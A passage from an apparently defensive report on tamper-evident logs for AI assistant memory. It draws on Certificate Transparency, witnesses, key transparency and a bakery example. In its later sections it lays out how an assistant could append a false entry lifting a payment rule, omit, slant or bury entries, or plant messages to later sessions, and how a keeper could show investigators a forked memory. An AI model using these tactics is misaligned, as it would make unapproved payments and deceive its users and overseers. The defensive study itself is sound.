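Other designs for AI memory use trees that each cover only part of the store. *MemMark* (2026) builds one for each session's decisions about what to remember, and saves an inclusion proof beside each record. If most of the log were lost, someone could still check a surviving record against the signed root. Saidi's system builds a tree over the entries each search returns, in order, and includes its root in a signed receipt. After a disputed payment, an investigator could use the receipt to check whether the search had returned d3.

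None of these trees would reject the false addition d7. Ouyang and Hou tested a version of their system that had signatures and inclusion proofs but no check on where entries came from. That version stopped an attack that planted entries without a registered key, but failed against two others in which the harmful entry had the agent's own valid signature.

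## How Certificate Transparency works and how its logs fail

An author with a valid key can sign a false entry such as d7, and the web has the same problem with certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it has to check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. The bank's server therefore sends a certificate, a signed statement that links the key to the bank's domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements, and each browser has a list of authorities it accepts. In general, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so one hacked authority can endanger every website.

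Certificate Transparency is a system of public Merkle-tree logs in which a website's owner can look for false certificates.

### The DigiNotar breach

The security firm Fox-IT investigated the collapse of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what happened. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the intrusion.

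DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's subdomains. For weeks, someone used it to intercept traffic to Google from roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had kept the breach secret. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), it acknowledged the breach only after someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, received a certificate warning and posted about it on a forum. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, which in effect shut down its certificate business, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported.

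Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but called the list incomplete, and nobody could establish the total. DigiNotar generally stored its log files on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries were therefore only weak evidence, and the investigators could not conclude from a lack of them that nothing had happened.

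### One certificate from request to browser

Certificate Transparency stores the record with other organisations. Suppose Harlow Mills, the bakery's flour supplier, wants a certificate for its website:

1. Harlow Mills sends its public key to a certificate authority, which checks that Harlow Mills controls the domain.
2. The authority prepares a "precertificate", which contains the same information as the final certificate, and submits it to several logs.
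3. Each log checks that the submission traces back to an authority it accepts. It then returns a Signed Certificate Timestamp, which is a dated and signed promise to publish the certificate.
4. The authority puts these promises in the final certificate and sends it to Harlow Mills.
5. Each log adds the entry to its tree and signs a new head. In the original design it has to do this within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
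6. When a customer visits the website, the browser checks the promises and refuses the connection if there are too few.

The check in step 3 prevents people from filling the logs with junk certificates. The deadline in step 5 is a compromise that lets the authority issue the certificate at once instead of waiting for the log to update its tree.

A signed promise also makes the log accountable. If a log's promise is dated Monday and the log can't produce an inclusion proof on Wednesday, anyone who holds the promise can show that the log broke its rules. Laurie and colleagues designed this check to happen later to avoid delaying the connection, so the browser accepts a promise without proof that the log has fulfilled it.

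In this system the certificate authority is the author, and the log's operator is the writer and keeper. Anyone can be an auditor or a monitor. Harlow Mills, or a service it hires, can read every new entry and look for certificates that it never requested for its domain.

### Why leaving a certificate out is costly

Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days usually needs promises from two different logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. The logs must belong to at least two operators, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. If a certificate comes with no promises, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*.

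The logs depend on Chrome's refusal to accept unlogged certificates. Otherwise, an intruder who obtained a false certificate for Google could avoid submitting it, and a search of the logs would find nothing wrong. The refusal forces the intruder to either publish the certificate where Google can see it or keep one that Chrome won't accept.

Other browsers do much the same. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) confirms that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognises the logs on Chrome's list. Apple decides for itself which logs to accept. Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, reports in *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* that some authorities relied on two new logs that Chrome accepted but Apple didn't yet, so their certificates failed on Apple devices. Browsers refuse such certificates even when the authorities are honest, as these were.

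Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs is at least 70 days old, and a company's administrator can exempt some certificates. Someone who stole a log's signing key could forge its promises, though they would normally need keys from two operators to satisfy the rule. A weakness in the signature algorithm would be worse, because it would expose every log that used it.

Certificate Transparency detects false certificates but does not prevent them, as Laurie and colleagues state at the outset. An intruder who repeated the DigiNotar attack today could still obtain the logs' promises for a false Google certificate and use it in Chrome. The certificate should appear in public logs within a day, and Google could then find it. Google would still have to get the certificate revoked or the authority removed from browsers' lists, through procedures outside the protocol. Detection also requires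 somebody to read the logs and act, which took a long time after an authority called Fina began issuing unauthorised certificates in 2024.

Even so, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) credits the system with exposing several certificate authorities that browsers then stopped trusting. Ayer writes that wrongly issued certificates usually went unnoticed before the system existed.

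### Static logs and Chrome's 2026 rules

The original logs, which follow a 2013 specification called RFC 6962, became expensive as the web grew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's logs at "approaching seven figures". The main reason was that each log stored its data in a relational database, which had grown to between seven and ten terabytes. An earlier test log failed when it reached the database software's limit of 16 tebibytes.

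In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed static logs, which store the tree's tiles and the certificates in ordinary files of 256 items each. Operators can keep these files on cheap storage and don't need a database to work out each answer. A static log also adds a certificate to its tree before it returns the promise. This takes slightly longer but removes the day-long gap between the two. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows static logs a delay of at most one minute.

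Let's Encrypt stopped accepting certificates in its old logs on 30 November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for 28 February 2026. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page (2026), last updated in September, lists only static logs as operating. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) reports that the first static log costs about $10,000 a year to run. Let's Encrypt's figure covered several large logs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the saving is clearly substantial.

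The system's security depends on having several independent log operators, and high costs discourage organisations from becoming one. Ristić counted only five organisations running the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. The load on logs will also grow, because by March 2029 certificates will last at most 47 days and websites will need new ones more often.

When Chrome introduced static logs, it still required every certificate to have at least one promise from an old-style log. In *Discussion*, a November 2025 message from the Chrome team to log operators, DeBlasio (2025) explained that Chrome did this because the new software might have failed in several logs at once and some monitors could not yet read the new format. DeBlasio proposed dropping the requirement, and Chrome's published policy no longer contains it.

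From 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate authorities to log every precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before they issue the certificate. Previously, the policy only recommended logging precertificates within 24 hours of issuing them. Logging the final certificate is still only recommended, although DigiCert tells customers in *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* that it is compulsory.

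Chrome already rejected unlogged certificates, but other software might accept them. Under the new rule, an authority that issues one breaks the terms on which Chrome trusts it, and Google can restrict or remove that authority.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

A new type of certificate would make it impossible for an authority to issue one without logging it. It is being developed mostly to keep certificates small. A certificate with promises from two logs carries at least three signatures, one from the authority and one from each log. With the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-44, three signatures take up 7,260 bytes, which a server must send every time it presents the certificate.

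*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the order of signing and logging. The authority would add Harlow Mills's details to its own log of everything it issues, then sign a value that covers them. Other organisations, called cosigners, would check that the log was operating correctly and add their signatures. The certificate would consist of Harlow Mills's entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures. An authority therefore can't issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree, according to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026).

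If a browser has already downloaded certain hashes from the tree, the server can send the proof without the signatures. Cloudflare and Google are testing this version. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome. The largest proof was 512 bytes, and Valenta expects 700 to 800 bytes if the whole web adopts the system. For safety, a traditional certificate backs each experimental one.

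Google plans to have some existing log operators start the public system in early 2027, and to set up a separate list of authorities for these certificates in the third quarter. Those dates may change, because Google set them before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026. Benjamin and colleagues call their January text an early draft and expect most details to change.

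In this design the authority writes its own log and helps keep it, so the system relies on the cosigners to catch the authority if it rewrites the log.

### Twenty-three log failures

The logs themselves have failed fairly often. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, a 2025 talk, counted 23 failures since 2016, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
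|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add a certificate but never did | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed an inconsistent head | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| The log contained an inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Someone gained access to the log's private key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes six of the failures to logs that issued promises to include certificates before actually adding them to the tree, and suspects the same cause in four unexplained cases. Such a log can fall behind and miss its deadline for adding a certificate, or never add it. Another six failures resulted from using databases. A log never needs to update or delete an entry, so a database adds features that the log must not use. It also adds ways to fail and makes recovery harder.

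Two failures came from configuration mistakes. In 2016 an operator reused a real log's signing key for a test log, so the same key signed two different histories. To an outsider, this looks the same as an operator deliberately presenting a split view. Ayer attributes two more failures to cosmic rays, one to manual administration, and one to an operator with too few resources.

Only one of the 23 came from a security compromise. In May 2020 an attacker broke into servers belonging to DigiCert, a certificate authority that also runs logs, through a flaw in its server-management software. Rowley (2020) announced in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the attacker had gained access to one log's signing key. The attacker apparently hadn't noticed the key and was using the servers for something else.

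Ayer attributes none of the failures to an operator who altered a log on purpose. This is encouraging, but outsiders usually depend on the operator to explain what happened, and a dishonest operator could blame a bug. When Chrome retired the compromised log, O'Brien wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (2020) that Chrome can't tell whether misbehaviour is accidental or intentional, and that its policy allows for this by requiring several promises.

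Ayer recommends that a log return a promise only after it has signed and stored a head that covers the certificate. He also recommends that operators store the data in simple files, and that the software detect reused keys and prevent two programs from writing to the same log. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring software downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, one of DigiCert's logs. The root it computed for the tree didn't match the root the log had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. The correct hash of that entry wasn't in the tree, so Ayer tried flipping each bit of the hash in turn and found that one of the altered hashes was. Its first byte was 10110110 instead of 10110111.

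The likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray, that changed the hash before the log signed its head. DigiCert had no way to repair the log:

- It could not replace the certificate with one that matched the wrong hash, because finding one would mean breaking SHA-256.
- It could not sign a corrected root for the same number of entries, because two different roots for one size are what monitors treat as proof of tampering.
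- If it carried on, every later root would also depend on the wrong hash, and no monitor could reproduce any of them from the certificates.

An earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018 was easier to fix. Its operator could correct the entries the log returned so that they matched its signed heads, as Andrew Ayer explained in a message reporting the Yeti 2022 fault. In Yeti's case, the signed heads were wrong. DigiCert stopped accepting new certificates into the log, and browsers prepared to retire it.

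Websites kept working because their certificates also had promises from other logs. At the time, Chrome and Apple required two to five promises per certificate, depending on how long it lasted. At least one had to come from a log that browsers still accepted. The others could come from retired logs, as long as browsers had accepted those logs when the promises were issued, so promises from Yeti 2022 still counted. A certificate would stop working only if every log that had issued a promise for it failed.

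If two logs each had a 5% chance of failing during a certificate's lifetime, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one case out of 400. But failures can be connected. One operator's configuration mistake in 2020 damaged two logs, and a database problem in 2023 took three logs offline for weeks. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring logs from two different operators, though operators that run the same software may still share its bugs.

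### Applying this to the bakery's memory

The same accident could happen to the bakery's log if a bit flipped in the hash of d3 just before the keeper signed the next head. The text of d3 would still be correct, but no later head would match the entries. A harness that stops payments whenever a check fails would stop them permanently. If the developer set it to ignore the failure, it would also ignore real tampering. In an ordinary editable file, the same fault would corrupt at most one character.

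The developer should therefore save every entry in at least two logs with different operators. If one log fails, the harness can rely on the other while the developer starts a replacement. The second log also prevents a dishonest keeper from dropping d3 by claiming that a cosmic ray ruined the old log and starting a new one. Two copies in the same company's database would not offer this protection, since one mistake or one administrator could damage both.

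Broken promises were the most common type of failure in Ayer's count, and an assistant can easily make one too. If it tells the baker "I'll remember that" before the harness has saved d3, a crash a second later will lose the rule while the baker still believes it was saved. The harness should show a confirmation only after the logs have stored the entry and signed new heads.

The browser's refusal is harder to copy. A certificate benefits its holder, so an attacker who leaves it out of the logs loses that benefit. But d3 is a restriction, so an assistant that omits it is free to pay. The developer could have the harness block every payment unless the logs contain the baker's approval for that invoice, so that a missing entry would prevent a payment instead of allowing one. A false approval would still work until somebody noticed it, just as a false certificate does.

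Strict enforcement also makes the logs a bottleneck. Ristić describes it as "terrifying" that authorities can't issue usable certificates if too few logs respond, although this hadn't yet caused a global outage. The bakery could reasonably delay a payment while a log was down, but it would be excessive to stop the assistant from writing a short email because it couldn't verify d4.

An assistant's memory can't be public in the way that certificate logs are. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals relatively little. Some owners still object because, for example, a domain name can reveal an unannounced product, but DigiCert has not let its customers opt out of logging since 1 June 2026. The bakery's memory contains payment details and might contain a note about the baker's health. The assistant's developer could publish only the log heads, which would let outsiders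 check that the log had only grown but not look for false entries such as d7. Google and companies such as Ayer's can search public certificate logs continuously, but the baker might be the only suitable monitor for the bakery's log.

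## Who checks a log: witnesses, auditors and monitors

The baker knows whether d7, "The user has lifted the payment rule", is true, but can't easily tell whether an investigator sees the same memory. An outside firm can compare hashes all day without learning what the baker said. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide for people who build such logs, lists four checks:

1. The entry is in the log.
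2. Each new head extends the old one.
3. Everyone sees the same entries.
4. The entries themselves are right.

An auditor does the first three checks, which test the keeper, and a monitor does the fourth, which tests the author. The guide warns that people often do only some of these checks and then assume they have verified the log.

### Two valid versions of one memory

Suppose the assistant pays an invoice without asking, the baker complains, and the company that keeps the memory wants to look blameless. It shows the baker the true log and builds a second one for the investigator:

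| | Baker's version | Investigator's version |
|---|---|---|
| d3 | "Do not send payments without asking me first" | "Send payments without asking me" |
| Entries | 7 | 7 |
| Inclusion proof for d3 | c, g, l | c, g, l |
| Root | hash(0x01, k, l) | hash(0x01, k′, l) |
| Company's signature | Valid | Valid |

The three hashes in the proof are the same in both versions because they cover the other six entries. Only the hashes between d3 and the root differ. The baker and the investigator each compute a root, find that it matches their signed head, and conclude that the log is sound. Both versions also extend the August head, which covered only d0 to d2.

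Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder for AI agents by forking a log of 10,000 events at ten places. Neither the hash chain nor the hash tree detected any of the forks, because each version was valid on its own. The recorder detected all ten once it could compare the versions with heads published elsewhere.

If the baker and the investigator compare heads, they will find two different roots for the same seven entries, both signed by the company. That proves misconduct unless someone stole the company's key. If one head covers seven entries and the other nine, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the company can't produce. The company also has to maintain the deception permanently. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that each reader's later heads must keep extending the version that reader first saw, or the reader's software will detect the inconsistency.

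### Why browsers never compared heads

The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to exchange heads with one another, which engineers call gossip. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that this never happened because browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, drafted a method for gossip but abandoned it, and apparently no browser ever adopted one.

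Chrome runs a more limited check on a small sample of connections. It asks Google whether Google knows of the log's promise to include the certificate, without revealing exactly which promise it means. If Google should know of the promise but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate. This can expose a certificate that a log never published, but only if Google does its part honestly.

Comparing heads is much easier for the bakery, because few people read its memory and they already talk to each other. Apple's iMessage compares heads between users for the same reason. But the comparison has to include the head that the harness used. If the baker's phone and the accountant both have the true head but the harness read a different version, their two heads will match and the comparison will miss the fraud. The harness should therefore save the head it used in the record of each payment.

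### Witnesses

A witness spares readers from having to find one another. It is an independent party that countersigns heads:

1. The keeper sends the witness a new head and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks the keeper's signature, then checks the proof against the last head it signed for that log.
3. If both are valid, the witness countersigns the new head and saves it in place of the old one. Otherwise it refuses.
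4. Readers accept a head only if it has enough countersignatures.

An honest witness that has signed the baker's log head won't sign the investigator's, because no consistency proof connects them. A witness stores only one head per log, so volunteers can afford to run witnesses free of charge. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used about 40 lines of code to add witnesses to a service for looking up encryption keys. The witnesses delay each new head by less than a second, and readers accept a head that any two of three witnesses have signed.

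The number of countersignatures matters a great deal. Suppose there are n witnesses, the baker's phone requires a of them, and the investigator requires b. Two conflicting versions need a + b countersignatures, and each honest witness will supply at most one. At least a + b − n witnesses must therefore be dishonest:

| Witnesses | Baker requires | Investigator requires | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
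|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Valsorda writes that a split view would require a quorum of witnesses to collude with the log. But with a quorum of two out of three, one dishonest witness is enough if the other two each see a different version. Requiring all three is much safer, but then readers can't accept new heads if one witness goes offline. Valsorda warns about the third row and recommends that anyone monitoring such a log see countersignatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses.

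The witnesses also have to be independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that volunteers around the world run as witnesses. A single Google team, TrustFabric, backs all of them, and the post calls for more independent organisations to join.

A keeper can still mislead readers by serving an old head. The August head is genuine and has genuine countersignatures, so a harness that accepted it in November would load only d0, d1 and d2. Valsorda closed a similar gap in his first version by checking the time on the countersignatures. That log publishes a fresh head at least once a day, so readers can reject heads much older than that.

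A keeper could also copy the other six entries into a new log and ask the witnesses to sign its first head, but they would have no earlier head of that log to compare it with. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification that applies witnesses to AI agents, says readers must not treat such a countersignature as evidence of an intact history.

In that design, the agent's memory stays where it is, and a witnessed log stores only the memory's SHA-256 hash. When a new session starts, the agent hashes the memory again and compares the result with the logged hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the memory since the agent recorded the hash but, according to the draft, doesn't show that the contents were true. More than 600 agents use the project's own log, which publishes a head every five minutes. As of August 2026, nobody outside the project had built a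 working checker from the specification.

Reviewers found serious bugs in the project's checker. It sometimes verified a signature with a key taken from the record it was testing, so a forger could invent a history, sign it with a new key and include that key. Another bug let a forger fake proofs for logs of more than 2³² entries. A reader who relies on one program to check a log is trusting whoever wrote that program, which is a good reason to have at least two independent ones.

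### Publishing heads on a blockchain

Witnesses settle a dispute only if both sides accept them. Suppose the bakery's agent and Harlow Mills's agent arrange a delivery, and the two businesses later disagree about who authorised it. Each may distrust a log that the other one keeps, and they may never have agreed on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder, Agent Flight Recorder, for cases like this, in which the operator of the log may be a party to the dispute. It publishes heads on a public blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain:

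1. The recorder collects a batch of events, such as 100, and builds a Merkle tree over them with root M(t).
2. It links the batch to the previous one by computing R(t) = hash(M(t), R(t − 1)).
3. It sends R(t), which is 32 bytes long, and a link to the previous head to a program of about 30 lines on the blockchain. The program stores them with the sender's identity, the batch number and the time.
4. An investigator who later wants to check an event gets it from the operator with an inclusion proof, computes the head, and compares it with the published one.

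If the operator publishes two heads for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each publication takes on a test network and estimated the fees from assumed prices. For 100,000 events, at one per second, they compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a "layer 2" network, which is cheaper because it bundles transactions before recording them on Ethereum:

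| Events per batch | Time covered by a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Smaller batches are safer because an intruder can rewrite any events recorded since the last published head. At these prices, publishing a head after each of the bakery's seven entries would cost about $48 on Ethereum and less than two cents on layer 2.

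The blockchain doesn't store the events, so if the operator loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the published head proves only that a log existed. The operator can also delay publication unless someone is watching. The investigator has to know which blockchain identity belongs to the agent, or the operator could publish a different version under a second identity.

Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't measure any alternative to a blockchain, but they acknowledge that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on one. A company that sells an assistant could name its witnesses when the baker signs up. The blockchain seems more useful between businesses that have no such agreement.

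Sometimes the user keeps the log. If the assistant runs on the baker's own computer, the baker could approve a payment, regret it, and delete the approval before complaining to the developer. *Right to History* proposes a log for agents on personal computers, but acknowledges that someone with root access can rebuild the entire tree. The design allows for comparing tree heads with outsiders but doesn't yet do so.

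### Hardware that signs each position once

Witnesses and published heads expose a split view after the keeper has created it. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed a small trusted component that makes it impossible for the keeper to create one. The component holds a log, signs statements about it, and has no command for replacing a value. Its main commands are:

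- append(x), which puts the value x at the next position n and computes a running hash, d(n) = hash(n, x, d(n − 1))
- lookup(n), which returns a signed statement of the value at position n
- end(z), which returns a signed statement of the last value, together with z, a random number that the reader has just chosen

The company would append the hash of each of the baker's entries. Once position 3 held the hash of the true d3, the component would never sign a different value for that position, so the company would have nothing to show the investigator to support the false version. The random number would prevent the company from reusing a signed statement from August, so truncation would fail too. One component can hold several logs, so readers must know in advance which log contains the baker's memory.

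Chun and colleagues focused mainly on services that run on several computers, some of which may be faulty or hostile. In the standard design, N computers can guarantee correct results only if at most ⌊(N − 1)/3⌋ of them are faulty. With four computers, two faulty ones can make each of the two honest ones accept a different request as the first. If every computer has the trusted component, it can't give conflicting answers to the same question, and the limit rises to ⌊(N − 1)/2⌋. A service can then tolerate one faulty computer with three machines instead of four, or two faulty computers with five instead of seven. In a test with a file server, the version with the trusted component was about 4% slower than the standard design and 24% slower than a single unprotected server.

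They tested the component only as software. They suggest five ways to build it, but only two work against a dishonest operator: a service run by a separate trusted provider, and tamper-resistant hardware. The other three protect against an intruder who takes over the main application. An assistant company that ran the component on its own servers would need the hardware, and the baker would have to trust its manufacturer. The component would also accept d7, as other logs do.

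### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said its staff had entered the addresses by mistake during internal tests. The certificates appeared in public logs, where anyone could have found them.

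With one of these certificates and its private key, someone able to intercept traffic could have impersonated Cloudflare's service to software that trusted Fina. Fina was on Microsoft's default list of trusted authorities, but not on Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's or Chrome's. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify that claim.

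Fina revoked nine of the twelve certificates itself, the first after 33 minutes and others after several weeks, but Cloudflare noticed none of this. On 1 September 2025 someone posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. It began to investigate only after a message on a public mailing list on 3 September. That day *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) publicly listed the three certificates that were still valid, and Fina revoked them the next morning. Other people then searched the logs and found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for an address belonging to Oracle.

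Cloudflare operates certificate logs and offers its customers a service that watches them, yet it admitted three failures in monitoring its own certificates:

1. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
2. It didn't filter alerts well enough, and there were too many legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand.
3. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

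The logs were useful once somebody checked them. Cloudflare declared an incident at 12:08 and had a list of nine certificates by 12:23, whereas DigiNotar's investigators never established how many false certificates had been issued. But Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require authorities to log certificates, but most of the software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs.

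A baker is unlikely to be more diligent than Cloudflare, and will soon ignore the notifications if the assistant sends one for every note it saves. It would be better to send one only when an entry affects payments, as d6 and d7 do. But software would have to recognise such entries, and it could miss those in a category that nobody thought to include, as happened in Cloudflare's first failure.

When a log is checked also matters. Transparency.dev compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which can stop a thief if a guard is watching but otherwise only help the police afterwards. An assistant can pay an invoice within seconds of saving d7, so the harness could hold the next payment until the baker has confirmed the change.

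### Key transparency

Users of messaging apps are in a similar position to the baker, since their records are private and they can't be expected to hire a monitoring firm. To send an encrypted message, an app asks the company's server for the recipient's public key. A dishonest server could supply its own key and read the message. Key transparency is a way for users' devices to detect this. In CONIKS, an early design by Melara and colleagues, it works like this:

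1. The company turns each username into a long number, using a function that only the company can compute but whose result anyone can verify.
2. The digits of that number, in binary, determine a path through a hash tree, so each username has only one possible position.
3. At that position the company stores a hash of the username and key, mixed with random data so that nobody can guess them.
4. At regular intervals the company signs the root of the tree along with a hash of the previous signed root.
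5. The user's phone requests the proof for its own position and checks that the key is the one it created.

A monitor has to read every entry in a certificate log because a false certificate could be anywhere, but in CONIKS a user's phone has to look in only one place. Melara and colleagues calculated that the phone would download less than 20 kilobytes a day, even if the company running the service had billions of users. Checking that the company shows everyone the same tree takes another 2.5 kilobytes.

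Several large messaging services now use key transparency. Cloudflare has checked WhatsApp's log since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are talking to*. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) announced it for Messenger's encrypted chats. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, introduced its version on 11 August 2026 (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). Each user's app regularly checks that user's own record, and outside auditors confirm that each update changes only one record and leaves the history intact. The auditors also countersign the result, which makes them witnesses too. They see only scrambled data, never phone numbers or keys.

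Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that volunteers as one of these auditors, reports that the app requires signatures from all three auditors, which are run by Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and Signal. The signatures must be less than a week old. A malicious server could therefore show different users different logs for at most a week before their apps displayed warnings.

Yen describes an attack that would also work on the bakery's memory. A malicious server could replace someone's key, intercept a few messages, and then restore the true key. A contact who looked only before and after would see nothing wrong, so contacts' devices need to check what changed in between. Similarly, an assistant could add d7, pay the invoice, and then add d8, "The payment rule applies again". The list of current settings would show "ask first" both before and after, so the baker's phone has to read every new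 entry in the log, which is easy when there are only a few a week.

An assistant company could combine the two kinds of tree. Each user would have a private log, and the company would put the log's latest root at that user's position in a single tree for all users. Witnesses would then countersign one head for the whole company instead of one for each user, and they wouldn't see anyone's notes. With a billion users, the proof for the baker's position would take about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. The phone would also need a consistency proof for the baker's own log. To show the investigator a different memory, the company would need a second head for the shared tree, which honest witnesses would refuse to sign.

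Checking whether entries are correct is harder to carry over to AI memory. Signal's app created the user's key, so it can check the record by comparing two strings. The baker's phone has no matching string to compare with the entry "The user has lifted the payment rule". Even if it has kept the baker's messages, something still has to judge whether any of them meant that.

By default, a CONIKS user who finds a false key can complain but can't prove that the company inserted it. Under the strict option, other users' apps reject a new key unless the user has signed the change with the old one. A developer could likewise require the baker's signature on any entry that relaxes d3. The harness would then ignore d7, but the baker would have to approve each real change on the phone.

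### Who could check an assistant's memory

| | Can check that nobody altered the log | Can check that the entries are right |
|---|---|---|
| The baker | Only with software | Yes, if the baker reads them |
| The baker's phone | Yes, automatically | Only by matching exact text or signatures |
| An outside auditor | Yes, without seeing the notes | No, unless the baker shares the conversations |
| Another AI model | Yes, but ordinary software is more reliable | Partly, by comparing them with the conversations |

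The phone is the obvious place to check hashes, but the assistant company probably wrote the app that would do it, and a dishonest company could release an update that always reports success. Trail of Bits wrote its auditing program from scratch and published the code, and an assistant's users would benefit from a similar independent checker. It could also run on the accountant's computer, which would keep a second copy of the saved head in case the phone was lost.

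An outside auditor costs little and can protect many users at once. But it would be a mistake to tell the baker that the auditor has "verified" the memory, because the auditor's signature would also cover d7.

Another AI model could do the reading that the baker won't. Given d7 and the conversation that produced it, the model could look for the sentence in which the baker lifted the rule. It should have to quote that sentence, so ordinary software can confirm that the words appear in one of the baker's messages and not in, say, an email the assistant was reading. The baker would hear only about entries for which the model found no support.

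One drawback is that the second model needs access to private conversations. It may also misread a sentence in the same way as the first, particularly if both come from the same company. A quotation can also be genuine and still not support the entry. If the baker wrote "stop asking me about payments to the flour supplier", the quotation would pass the software's test, but d7 would lift the rule for every other supplier too.

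## What an author can still do by adding entries

Suppose the bakery's memory has every protection described so far. Nobody can overwrite an entry, independent witnesses countersign each log head, and the baker's phone checks every proof. The assistant can still append d7, "The user has lifted the payment rule", and pay the next invoice. Every check will pass, because the log is intact.

These designs protect the record of what an author wrote, but they can't make the entries true or show that the author recorded everything it should have. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit in their design for tree-shaped logs, writing that "a malicious client could insert garbage". Their "client" is the party that submits events, so when an assistant writes its own memory, the client is the AI model.

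An author with nothing more than permission to append has at least five ways to weaken d3:

| Method | What the assistant does after d6 |
|---|---|
| False entry | Appends "The user has lifted the payment rule" |
| Omission | Appends nothing when the baker says "Ask me about refunds too" |
| Slanted summary | Appends "The user has approved every payment this autumn and replies slowly to questions" |
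| Message to later sessions | Appends "Pay Harlow Mills on the day the invoice arrives" |
| Burying | Appends harmless notes until d3 drops out of view |

The author may do these things deliberately, by mistake, or because an outsider's text has misled it, and the log looks the same in all three cases.

### False entries

Many defences look for suspicious content, such as hidden commands. They may miss a false entry like "The user has lifted the payment rule", because an honest assistant might write the same sentence after an ordinary conversation.

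*Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this weakness by adding plain false statements to an established memory benchmark. The statements got past content screening, and the paper argues that a better screening program wouldn't change the result. It also tested a defence in which the harness searches the memory by scoring each entry for similarity to the query and adding a bonus if the source is trustworthy. The bonus could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but false statements worded like the query gained 0.32 in similarity. The defence did no better than having none (p = 0.80), and the paper concludes that no weighting would make this kind of score work at the similarities it measured.

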